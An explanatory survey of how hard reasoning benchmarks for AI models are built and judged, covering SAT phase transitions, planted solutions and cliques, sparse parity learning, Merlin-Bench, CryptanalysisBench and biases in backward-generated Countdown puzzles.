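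Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable. Their accuracy was near 100% at density 3.5, where all the formulas had solutions, and fell towards zero at 5.0 and above, where almost none did. GPT-5 and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 were the main exceptions at high density. GPT-5 was the only model that called steadily fewer formulas satisfiable as density rose, but this decline was much more gradual than the actual drop in satisfiable formulas and came later.

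The numbers of decision points the models reported also showed no peak near the threshold. They mostly stayed low or varied erratically, while MiniSat's count rose and fell as expected. These reported counts are weak evidence of how the models work, because a language model has no counter for such steps and may just write a plausible number. Zhang and colleagues also regard the counts as a product of the written text. The token counts that Hazra and colleagues measured for R1 are better evidence of effort, since they don't rely on the model's own report.

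Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise unsatisfiable formulas at densities where most formulas have solutions. They generated formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0 and kept only the unsatisfiable ones, collecting 70 at each of 13 sizes between 5 and 140 variables. The models' success fell as the formulas grew, dropping sharply from 25 variables onwards. Because every formula in this test is unsatisfiable, a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100%.

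### Paired formulas

Zhang and colleagues solved this problem by pairing each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one. They changed one literal's sign, swapped in another variable, or deleted a clause, and stopped as soon as MiniSat found a solution. The two formulas have the same variables and almost the same density, so neither density nor length reveals the answer. The satisfiable formula is also demanding, because any solution must violate the original version of the edited clause. Otherwise, it would solve the unsatisfiable formula too.

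Their measure, the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both formulas correctly. The table compares it with plain accuracy for four invented ways of answering 70 pairs.

| Way of answering | Satisfiable formulas right | Unsatisfiable formulas right | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 70 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Coin flips, on average | 35 | 35 | 50% | 25% |
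| Misses some contradictions | 70 | 42 | 80% | 60% |
| Always correct | 70 | 70 | 100% | 100% |

A model that always answers "satisfiable" would have scored 100% on the unpaired formulas at density 3.5 and nearly zero at 5.5. On pairs it scores 50% at any density, which could be mistaken for partial ability, but its ADR is zero. An ADR below 25% therefore usually means that a model gives the same answer to both members of most pairs, not that it is worse than chance in any useful sense.

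GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables. With 70 pairs, sampling error alone could move this by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Most models without special training in reasoning had fallen below 0.2 by this size. At 50 variables GPT-5 fell to 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit, so this figure is a poor measure of what it could do with more time. The study includes no model newer than GPT-5, which has since been superseded, so the strongest systems of late 2026 can probably handle larger formulas than these results suggest.

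A comparison with 2-SAT, in which each clause has only two literals, helps show what the models found difficult. 2-SAT can be solved quickly because whenever one literal in a clause is false, the other must be true, and a program can follow these forced choices. GPT-5 remained accurate on 2-SAT with 50 variables, which suggests that reading the notation was not its main problem, but Claude Opus 4 was almost unable to tell 2-SAT pairs apart beyond 10 variables.

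The other comparison translated the 3-SAT pairs into a different problem, vertex cover, where the task is to choose a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. The translation preserves the answer, but GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27, close to what coin flips would give. Across all models, answers to the two versions agreed in 75% of cases, and a translation into a 3D packing puzzle gave 80% agreement. Zhang and colleagues take such agreement as evidence that results on SAT predict results on other problems of this kind. However, a model that answers "yes" to everything would show perfect agreement, and many of these models tended to answer "yes". GPT-5's drop on vertex cover suggests that skill on one version of a problem may not carry over to another, even when the two are mathematically equivalent.

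### When the model may use a solver

In an appendix to the 2025 study, Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the menu puzzles into MiniSat's input format, and MiniSat then solved them. Accuracy reached about 100% across the whole range of densities, including the region where the model had scored about 10% on its own. Clause density no longer mattered because translating a clause is equally easy wherever the formula lies relative to the threshold.

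A test with solver access therefore measures whether the model recognises the problem and translates it faithfully. The translation was easy in this experiment because the puzzles came from fixed templates, and the researchers point out that a simple conventional program could have done it. Ambiguous descriptions of real problems would be harder to translate, and nobody would know in advance that a SAT formula was the right translation.

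Using a solver is a shortcut only if the test is meant to measure the model's own search, which is a narrow part of what a model can do with 3-SAT. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the satisfiability threshold exists, and a Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT. Neither result shows how many variables either model could handle without a solver.

If the model can use a solver, the designer can still make the test harder by using formulas near the threshold with more variables, until the solver runs out of time. But a failure then mainly reflects the limits of the solver and the time allowed, unless the model was free to write a better solver.

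## Hiding a solution inside a random problem

When a random formula is too large for a solver to label, the designer can use backward generation, choosing an assignment first and then writing only clauses that it satisfies. This works even at densities far above the satisfiability threshold, where almost every random formula has no solution. The hard part is choosing the clauses without revealing the planted assignment.

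### How naive planting gives the answer away

The obvious method is to pick three variables at random for each clause, then pick their signs at random from the seven of eight patterns that the planted assignment satisfies. Each literal is true in four of those seven patterns, so it agrees with the planted assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2.

A solver can exploit this by majority vote, setting each variable to match the form, with or without "not", that appears more often. At density 4.2, a variable appears in about 12.6 clauses. The correct value leads by 1.8 appearances on average, but chance moves this lead by about 3.5 in either direction, so the vote gets about 70% of the variables right. It gets about 87% right at density 20 and more than 99% at density 100. Once clauses are plentiful, adding more therefore makes a naively planted formula easier. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues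 (2026) note in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that majority voting solves such formulas in linear time.

### Quiet planting

Quiet planting removes this signal by changing how often each type of clause appears. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) describes how to do this. The designer sets half the variables to true and half to false, and picks the variables of each clause at random. For each clause, the designer then draws the number of true literals from a chosen distribution and picks signs at random to match that number.

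Let p1, p2 and p3 be the shares of clauses with one, two and three true literals. The chance that a given literal is true is (p1 + 2·p2 + 3·p3)/3. Under naive planting the shares are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, so the chance is 4/7. Majority voting fails if the chance is exactly 1/2, so the designer needs p1 + 2·p2 + 3·p3 = 1.5. Many mixtures satisfy this, including the quiet mixture in the table below, where each extra true literal multiplies a sign pattern's probability by 0.618.

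| | Random clauses | Naive planting | Quiet planting | Parity planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No true literal | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One true literal | 37.5% | 42.9% | 57.3% | 75% |
| Two true literals | 37.5% | 42.9% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Three true literals | 12.5% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 25% |
| Chance that a literal is true | 50% | 57.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two literals in a clause are both true or both false | 50% | 42.9% | 38.2% | 50% |

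Krzakala and colleagues calculated that quietly planted formulas have the same distribution as random ones up to a certain density. They used the cavity method, so this is not a proof. They also found a range of settings in which planted 3-SAT formulas were the hardest satisfiable ones they knew of in 2012.

The last row of the table shows that two literals in the same clause still agree less often than chance, and the quiet mixture makes this bias stronger than naive planting does. A solver can combine these pairwise biases across the formula to recover the assignment. To remove them, the designer needs p3 + (p1 + p2)/3 = 1/2, because two literals always agree in a clause with three true literals and agree a third of the time in other clauses. Together with the earlier condition, this forces p3 = 1/4, p2 = 0 and p1 = 3/4.

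Every clause now has an odd number of true literals, so each clause is a parity constraint, an equation about whether a sum is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, solves such a system in about n³ steps for n variables, or a billion for 1,000 variables. Any 3-SAT formula that hides both signals and keeps every clause satisfied is therefore easy to solve for anyone who notices the parity. With four or more literals per clause, some mixtures hide both signals without turning the clauses into parity constraints.

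### Measuring how well a solution is hidden

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) uses the distribution complexity r to measure how well a planted solution is hidden. r is the size of the smallest group of literals in a clause that shows any bias. Naive planting has r = 1 because single literals are biased, the quiet mixture in the table has r = 2, and parity planting has r = 3.

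For r of 2 or more, the known general methods need about n^(r/2) clauses to find the planted assignment quickly, and about n log n clauses are enough to make it the only solution. With r = 3 and 10,000 variables, these figures are 1,000,000 and about 92,000, ignoring constant factors. The range between them is called a statistical-computational gap. A formula with 300,000 clauses would fall in this gap, so it would have only one solution, but the known general methods could not find it quickly.

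Feldman and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for statistical algorithms, which can only estimate averages over the distribution of clauses and cannot combine individual clauses exactly. Most standard methods in machine learning and optimisation have a statistical version. Gaussian elimination is an exception, and it solves parity formulas well inside the gap.

The usual remedy is to add noise by replacing a small share of the parity constraints with random clauses. Gaussian elimination then fails because the equations contradict one another, and recovering a parity rule from noisy examples is a standard hard problem. But the planted assignment violates about one in eight of the random clauses. If 5% of the clauses are random, it violates about 0.6% of all clauses, so the verifier has to accept assignments that satisfy nearly all of them. If the designer instead draws the noise only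 from clauses that the assignment satisfies, some bias in single literals or pairs returns.

Ahmadi and colleagues extended quiet planting to several solutions at once. The designer can choose how the solutions differ, which matters because a solver may exploit nearly identical solutions. The construction takes its sign patterns from an error-correcting code, a set of binary strings that all differ in many places. One standard code has strings of length 7 that differ in at least four places. It allows up to seven planted solutions in clauses of seven literals, with no bias in any group of three or fewer. A single solution could have r = 7 in such clauses, so planting more solutions makes them less well hidden. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian elimination also solves these instances unless the designer adds a little noise. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has used the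 method to test solvers, and the instances were among the hardest in that programme.

### The planted clique

The most studied hidden structure is a clique in a random graph. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and a clique is a group of points that are all linked to one another. The generator takes n points and flips a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. It then picks k points at random and adds every missing link among them. The system receives the finished graph and must either determine whether it contains a planted clique (detection) or list the clique's members (recovery).

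Random graphs naturally contain cliques, the largest with about 2·log2(n) points when n is large. A planted clique smaller than this can't be distinguished from the natural ones. A larger one can be found by exhaustive search, but the search takes about n^(c·log n) steps for some constant c, which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Fast methods need a clique of about √n points. With n = 10,000, each point has about 5,000 links, give or take about 50 by chance. Belonging to a clique of k points adds about k/2 links, which is 50 for k = 100 but only 13 for k = 27. Counting links therefore works only for cliques of several hundred points, but methods that combine evidence from the whole graph can find smaller ones. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, list the main ones and add their own.

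| Method | Clique size needed | With n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | just above 2·log2(n) | 27 |
| Counting small patterns of links (Kunisky and Mao) | 0.332·√n | 33 |
| Message passing (2015) | 0.61·√n | 61 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the table of links, detection only | √n | 100 |
| Second eigenvector (1998) | 10·√n | 1,000 |

Here, an eigenvector assigns a weight to each point in a way that picks out strongly connected groups, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the points within those groups are connected. Message passing repeatedly updates the estimate of each point's group membership using the estimates for the other points.

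A polynomial-time method exists for cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n, though its running time grows as the fraction shrinks. The gap therefore refers to cliques much smaller than √n when n is large, such as those of size n^0.4, for which nobody has published a polynomial-time method.

### What "provably hard" covers

No one has proved that the planted clique problem is hard for every fast algorithm. Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2019), in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that current techniques cannot prove such hardness for problems of this type, even assuming that P and NP differ. Researchers' claims of hardness combine theorems about particular kinds of algorithm, predictions from those theorems, and conjectures.

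The theorems show that statistical algorithms, some kinds of random local search, and low-degree polynomials fail on cliques much smaller than √n. A low-degree polynomial assigns each pair of points a number showing whether they are linked, multiplies small groups of these numbers, and adds up the products. Counting triangles, for example, takes a polynomial of degree 3. According to Wein's *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), polynomials of degree about log n can imitate many of the best known methods, including most of those based on eigenvalues and message passing.

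The prediction is that if low-degree polynomials fail, every fast algorithm fails. Hopkins stated this as a precise conjecture in 2018, limited to symmetric problems that remain solvable after a little random noise. The planted clique conjecture is separate, and holds that no polynomial-time algorithm detects cliques of n^(1/2 − ε) points, for any fixed ε above zero.

Hopkins's conjecture is false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) gave counterexamples to a version for somewhat slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao built random graphs in which every small set of links behaves exactly like fair coin flips, so low-degree polynomials gain no information from them. Yet a simple test can tell these graphs from truly random ones in about n² steps, even after noise is added.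 The test relies on an algebraic pattern that Mao deliberately built into the graphs, much as Gaussian elimination relies on parity.

This result doesn't provide a way to find planted cliques, which have no such known pattern. The planted clique conjecture had not been refuted as of September 2026, when Kunisky and Mao reported that no polynomial-time method was known for cliques much smaller than √n. But low-degree evidence is now weaker support for the conjecture, and for any claim that a new benchmark is hard. Hopkins's conjecture also never fully covered the clique problem, since resampling a small share of the links destroys the clique. In October 2026, Choi, Patil and Rinaldo described the low-degree bounds in their paper *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* as conjectural evidence about fast algorithms in general.

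### Do the theorems apply to small instances?

These results describe typical random instances as n grows to infinity, whereas a benchmark uses particular instances of finite size. They are still more relevant than NP-completeness, which concerns the worst case, because a generator draws its instances at random.

The size limit is a more serious objection. At n = 10,000, the figure of 27 is approximate. The expected number of natural cliques is about 12 with 21 points and about 0.0025 with 22 points, so the largest natural clique usually has 21 points. The figure of 33 is an extrapolation. Kunisky and Mao's guarantee uses patterns of at most log(n)/(5·log(log(n))) points, which is less than one point at this size, so the theorem doesn't show that their method works on such graphs, though it may well.

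An agent that can write code may also find a clique of 27 points at this size. A known trick is to guess a few members and search only among the points linked to all of them. Three random points all belong to the clique about once in 57 million tries, but a program can skip the seven in eight triples that are not fully linked. A correct guess leaves about 1,250 points, including the other 24 members. Message passing needs only about 22 members to find a clique among that many points, if its constant holds for such small graphs. The search would then take about seven million short runs, which is a lot of computation but practical.

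At n = 1,000,000 the gap is much wider, with 40 points for exhaustive search and 332 for Kunisky and Mao's method. But such a graph has 500 billion pairs of points, too many for a language model to read, and even a program would need about 60 gigabytes to store them. Planted formulas have a similar problem. With r = 3 and 100 variables, n^1.5 is 1,000 clauses and n log n is about 460, so the gap is only about a factor of two. The theorems don't show whether an instance of practical size is hard, so designers have to run the best available solvers on it.

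### A benchmark that hides structure on purpose

A designer can also build instances that are easy for anyone who finds their structure. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Merlin-Bench, which has 100 cases from 15 problem families. An AI agent searches the literature for special structure that makes a hard problem tractable, then writes a generator, a verifier and a reference solution based on it. The system being tested gets the instance and the rules but no description of the structure, and has 600 seconds to produce a proof that the verifier accepts.

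One case has 2,400 true-or-false variables. An answer must satisfy 7,197 clauses and reach the lowest possible total penalty on 9,600 optional ones. In the generator's original order, every clause involves only variables within a stretch of 12. A program can therefore process the variables in order, storing the lowest penalty for each of the 2^12 = 4,096 settings of the latest 12. The generator then shuffles the variables and flips some of their signs, so a solver has to recover the order before it can use this method.

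The compulsory clauses also leak information about a planted assignment, because each of their literals matches it with probability 2/3, which is higher than under naive planting. This doesn't reveal the answer, because the planted assignment doesn't necessarily have the lowest penalty.

In 36 cases the system sends a single answer, and in 24 it uses existing tools for checking proofs or programs. The other 40 are interactive proofs, in which the system answers a series of questions from the verifier. In one family, the system must show that two graphs have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks which one it picked. If the structures were the same, the system could only guess, and it would answer 24 such questions correctly about once in 17 million attempts.

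Shu and colleagues tested 11 combinations of a model and a harness, using ten models. The table shows five of the combinations, and the other six scored between 31 and 36.

| Model | Single answer (36) | Interactive (40) | Existing tools (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
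| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-5.6 models. The ranking also partly reflects how the designers chose the cases. They kept a case only if GPT-5.6 Sol could finish it when given the structure and reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed without them.

One experiment varied the hints that GPT-5.6 Terra received on the 40 interactive cases. Terra solved 9 without hints, 14 with practical advice such as recording messages and saving time for the submission, 9 with general advice about the right kind of method, and 22 when the prompt explained how the instance had been built and outlined a strategy. Its score without hints varied by less than one case across three runs, so the gain from 9 to 22 is far too large to be chance. In at least 13 cases, Terra could carry out the solution but didn't find it without help. It failed the other 18 cases even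 with the explanation.

Some failures had little to do with finding structure. Practical errors, such as sending badly formed messages or losing track of the exchange, affected 45% of Terra's attempts at the interactive cases and 17.5% of Sol's. Sol's failed attempts lasted 532 seconds on average, close to the time limit, so a longer limit might have raised its score.

With tools, Sol solved 12 of 18 cases from three of the single-answer families, and Terra solved 10. Without tools, each solved 2. On 18 easier cases that known fast algorithms can solve, each of the three GPT-5.6 models solved 17 or 18 with tools. Shu and colleagues conclude that such problems no longer separate strong systems from weaker ones once a model can write code.

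They also tested whether experience on the synthetic cases carries over to the existing tools. A model wrote a study guide from its own or another model's attempts, and a fresh copy of a model read the guide before working on 48 tool-based cases. Terra's success rate was 36% with a guide written without seeing any attempts and 51% with a guide that Sol had written from its attempts. Sol's rate rose from 65% to 73%, which is within the variation between runs. On two outside benchmarks, the changes ranged from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of five.

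New random seeds do little to protect this benchmark from contamination. A new seed relabels an instance without changing its structure, and Shu and colleagues have published their code and described many of the constructions in detail. A model trained on that material could know the structure in advance. The experiment with hints suggests this would help a lot, since Terra's score on the interactive cases more than doubled with hints.

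## Hidden functions as tests of what can be learned

A planted clique or assignment is hidden in a single instance. A designer can also hide a function, a rule that assigns a label to every input, and give the system labelled examples to learn it from.

The most studied case is k-sparse parity. The generator secretly picks k positions out of n. Each example is a random string of n bits, labelled 1 if the secret positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 6, the string 01101100 has three ones in them, an odd number, so its label is 1. Changing any one secret bit flips the label, and changing the other bits has no effect.

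With n = 100 and k = 6, there are 1,192,052,400 possible sets of secret positions. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 40 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is about one in 1,000. Very little data is therefore enough to identify the secret, but finding it is difficult. The designer can ask for the labels of new strings, which a guesser gets right half the time, or for the secret positions, which a guesser gets right once in 1.19 billion tries.

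### Why averages give almost no signal

Suppose a learner has found five of the six secret positions and predicts labels from those five. The prediction is right whenever the sixth secret bit is 0, which is half the time. Adding a wrong sixth position doesn't help, because the prediction is then right only when the wrong bit equals the missing one, which also happens half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a guess's accuracy gives no feedback about which positions are correct until all of them are.

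In 1998 Kearns turned this observation into a general limit on statistical algorithms, which work only from averages. In a statistical query, the learner asks for the average over all examples of any quantity between −1 and 1, and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. The parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so at most 1/τ² candidate sets can move that average by more than τ. With a tolerance of 0.1, one query can test at most 100 sets, and covering all 1.19 billion takes about 12 million queries. A tolerance of 0.001 allows a million sets per query, but estimating an average that precisely takes about a million examples. At a fixed tolerance, the number of queries grows in proportion to n^k, while the number of examples needed to identify the secret grows only as k log n.

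This limit matters for AI because gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, works almost entirely with averages. A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights. Gradient descent estimates how the average error over a batch of examples would change with each weight, then shifts the weights to reduce that error.

### Exact equations and noisy ones

A method that uses individual examples can easily learn a noiseless parity. Suppose the string 1101 has label 1 and 0101 has label 0. They differ only in the first position, so it must be one of the secret positions. Gaussian elimination systematically combines examples like this, and it works for any k. For 100 bits, 110 random examples are almost always enough, and the calculation takes about a million steps.

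Elimination fails when labels are noisy. If the generator flips each label with a 10% chance, combining two examples gives a correct equation 82% of the time, combining ten gives one 55% of the time, and combining 50 gives one about 50.0007% of the time. Elimination with 100 unknowns typically combines about 50, so its results are barely better than guesses. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes the best-known way to handle the noise, an algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. It collects a huge number of examples and looks for small groups whose combination isolates a single bit. Its running time grows roughly as 2^(n/log n), so for 1,000 bits the exponent is about 100, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 1,000 for trying every possible set of positions.

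A sparse secret is easier to find because there are fewer sets to try. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm learns a noisy k-sparse parity in time n^o(k), so the exponent of every known method grows in proportion to k. Nobody has proved that a faster algorithm is impossible. Researchers still rely on the hardness of noisy parity. For example, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes it to prove that another learning problem is hard.

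For a test, the size of the instance matters more than the conjecture. With n = 100, k = 6 and 10% noise, a program can try all 1.19 billion sets within minutes. It could also pick 100 examples at random, solve them as if all their labels were correct, and check the result on the rest. About one attempt in 38,000 would pick 100 correct labels. With n = 1,000, there are about 1.4 × 10^15 sets, and the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is about 10^−46.

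### Networks that learn parities suddenly

Barak and colleagues trained neural networks on noiseless sparse parities with fresh random examples at every step. They used strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 secret positions, 15 network designs, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least a fifth of the training runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates. A few other designs, including a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), needed batches of at least 16.

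In almost all the designs, the error stayed near that of guessing for most of the run and then fell rapidly. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k, close to the statistical-query limit. Barak and colleagues rejected the explanation that training wanders at random until it finds the right set, partly because of when runs succeeded. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first attempt, and each later attempt is slightly less likely to be the one that succeeds, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. How long a run took also depended mostly on the network's initial weights and much less on the order of the examples.

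Their analysis found that, in a simple network whose weights all start equal, the first gradient is larger at the secret positions than elsewhere by about n^(−(k−1)/2). With n = 50 and k = 3, this difference is about 0.02. With n = 100 and k = 6, it is about 0.00001, and detecting it takes around ten billion examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, although 40 examples are enough to identify the secret. Training gradually amplifies the difference while the accuracy stays flat. In the experiments, the largest change in any weight rose steadily during the plateau, so a researcher who tracked it could see progress that did not show in the error rate.

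When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a limited set of reused examples, the networks first memorised them, reaching zero training error while still failing on new strings. The error on new strings dropped only much later, a delay researchers call grokking. A designer who stops training early, or tests only on training examples, would therefore misjudge what the network can eventually learn.

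These instances were small. A 30-bit string has only 27,405 possible sets of four secret positions, which a program can search in a moment. On larger instances, training time grew faster than the fitted power of n, so extrapolating from the small ones underestimates it.

### What later work changed

Barak and colleagues proved that a simple network can learn a k-sparse parity from about n^(k+1) examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about n^(k−1) with a variant of gradient descent that uses only the direction of each large enough gradient. For n = 100, that is 10,000 times fewer examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Each example gives the method about n numbers per neuron, so the total number of queries is about n^k, which matches the statistical-query limit. The paper also lists a 2023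 method that needs only about n examples, but its network size and training time grow exponentially with n.

The statistical-query limit shows that for every learning method some parity is hard, but it doesn't explain why networks also fail on one fixed parity, such as the parity of all the bits, which a programmer could build into the method in advance. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains this failure for a standard network with one hidden layer and random initial weights. It proves that gradient descent with small random disturbances leaves the network hardly better than guessing unless the number of training steps grows exponentially with the number of secret bits. A network with one more neuron than there are secret bits can represent the parity exactly, so the failure comes from the training.

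Over 1,000 training steps, this theorem gives no guarantee unless the parity covers at least 125 bits, so it is consistent with the success of small networks on two to four secret bits. The guarantee also depends on the kind of network. Shoshani and Shamir note that other researchers have designed networks, admittedly contrived ones, that gradient descent can train to carry out Gaussian elimination.

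All these results assume that each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A generator that breaks this assumption creates a shortcut. Suppose each bit is 1 10% of the time and there are six secret positions. The label is then 1 for 66% of the strings with a 1 in a given secret position, but for 37% of those with a 1 in a given irrelevant position. A learner can therefore find the secret by averaging the labels of the strings with a 1 in each position. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that mixing such strings with ordinary ones lets gradient descent learn from about n examples.

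### A pretrained model that can write code

A hidden parity is a good test of a learning method because it shows how the computation needed for the search grows with n and k, whether the method learns gradually or suddenly, and how many examples it needs beyond the number required to identify the answer. These findings concern networks that start with random weights and learn only from the examples.

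A pretrained language model's training data usually covers parities and Gaussian elimination. If the model can run code, it may recognise a noiseless instance and solve it with a short program, in which case the lower bounds for gradient descent don't apply. As with SAT formulas, a correct answer then shows only that the model recognised the problem and used a solver.

A model without tools is limited mainly by its token budget, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Gaussian elimination with 100 unknowns takes about 5,000 row additions, or roughly 500,000 bits of output if the model writes out each new row in full. Testing whether a model can infer an unfamiliar rule would require a function that no standard algorithm fits.

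### Secret keys and CryptanalysisBench

Some encryption is based on the difficulty of solving noisy equations. In the learning with errors problem, the secret is a list of whole numbers. Each example gives a weighted sum of these numbers plus a small random error, reduced to its remainder after division by a fixed number. ML-KEM, an encryption standard that Chrome and Safari support, relies on a version of this problem with extra algebraic structure.

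In November 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI had found a much faster quantum algorithm for such structured problems. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concluded that they no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the unstructured version still appears to be hard. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm's advantage appears only at sizes far beyond those in use, so deployed systems remain secure for now. Still, the announcement came about a month after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a designer who relies on a problem being hard should recheck that assumption regularly.

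A secret key is a convenient planted answer because the tester can draw a new one for every run. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) uses 191 schemes for encryption, digital signatures and related purposes, most of them unsuccessful candidates from competitions held by NIST, the US standards agency. The agent can read a scheme's source code, while a separate program holds the secrets and responds only to permitted requests. The agent must submit a script that breaks the scheme without further help. The verifier runs it against freshly drawn secrets, so a stored key is useless. In games where a guess succeeds half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

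Researchers already knew practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. They knew of none for nearly all of the other 142, so Fluri and colleagues added three weakened variants of each, meant to take about 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60 and 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break. Such difficulty levels are hard to calibrate. The best known attacks on the AES cipher take about 2^16 operations with five rounds of scrambling, 2^40 with six and 2^100 with seven, so one extra round can make a feasible attack infeasible. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to help choose many of the weakened variants, and this sometimes introduced unintended flaws, which the tested models exploited.

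The table gives the share of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Known practical attack | Easy variant | Medium variant | Hard variant | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
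| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The last four columns cover the 142 schemes. Every model's score fell at each step from the easy variant to full strength, so the difficulty setting worked as intended on average. The first column is harder to interpret because the attacks are public, and a fresh secret, like a new seed in Merlin-Bench, doesn't stop a model from recalling the method. The full-strength scores also overstate skill at breaking designs. Of the 14 schemes that at least one model broke at full strength, models broke ten through errors in the supplied code and only two through a flaw in the design. Both design flaws were new as far as Fluri and colleagues know.

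These tasks have a planted key but no planted weakness that would let a solver recover it. For most of the 142 schemes, nobody knows whether a practical attack exists, so a failed attempt is as hard to interpret as a failure on an open problem.

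## Generating problems backwards from their answers

Backward generation starts from an answer and builds a problem around it, for example by choosing an assignment of variables and then writing a formula that it satisfies. Forward generation draws a random problem and uses a solver to find its answer.

Backward generation needs no solver, so a designer can make problems in bulk. Lample and Charton (2019) made 40 million calculus problems this way in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*. The answers are certain only if the designer builds each problem with an exact rule. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write planning problems around known solutions, and they note that such problems may contain flaws.

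The drawback is that the method determines how often each problem appears. In the six-number subset-sum puzzle, one selection adds up to 122 and two add up to 130, so picking selections at random produces the target 130 twice as often as 122. A backward generator produces each problem in proportion to the number of random choices that lead to it, which may have little to do with how common the problem is elsewhere or how hard it is.

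Naive planting leaks the answer through its literals. It is also 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular formula with 1,000 solutions as a particular formula of the same size with only one. This imbalance often makes a test easier. Hazra and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo did better on formulas with more solutions.

### The Countdown puzzle

In the television game Countdown, players combine numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. The game generates its problems forwards. As Alliot (2015) describes in *(The Final) Countdown*, the producers draw six numbers from a set of 24, and the players then look for a solution. Some draws have no solution. Lacasa and Luque (2012), in *Phase transition in the Countdown problem*, found that the chance of a solution changes sharply with how many numbers the player gets, much as a formula's satisfiability changes with clause density.

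AI researchers usually generate Countdown puzzles backwards. They pick a random way of grouping the numbers, fill in random operations and numbers, compute the result, and keep the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. For example, 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 gives the puzzle "reach 16 with 4, 3, 2 and 2". Park, Kaur and Arora identified two biases in this method in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025).

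The first bias comes from operations whose order doesn't matter. The puzzle "reach 10 with 1, 2, 3 and 4" can arise from 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 in 120 ways, because the numbers can be ordered in 24 ways and grouped in five. A puzzle built as A / (B − C / D) can arise from that form in only one way. Overall, the gap between the two forms is only five to one before any filtering, because reordering the numbers in A / (B − C / D) gives up to 24 different puzzles.

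The other bias comes from keeping only results between 1 and 99. Of the 9,801 ordered pairs of numbers in this range, 4,851 have a sum of 99 or less, and the same number have a positive difference. Only 473 have a product of 99 or less, and the same number divide evenly. Multiplication and division therefore pass the filter about 5% of the time, compared with about 50% for addition and subtraction. Park and colleagues conclude that each multiplication or division is about a tenth as likely to appear as each addition or subtraction.

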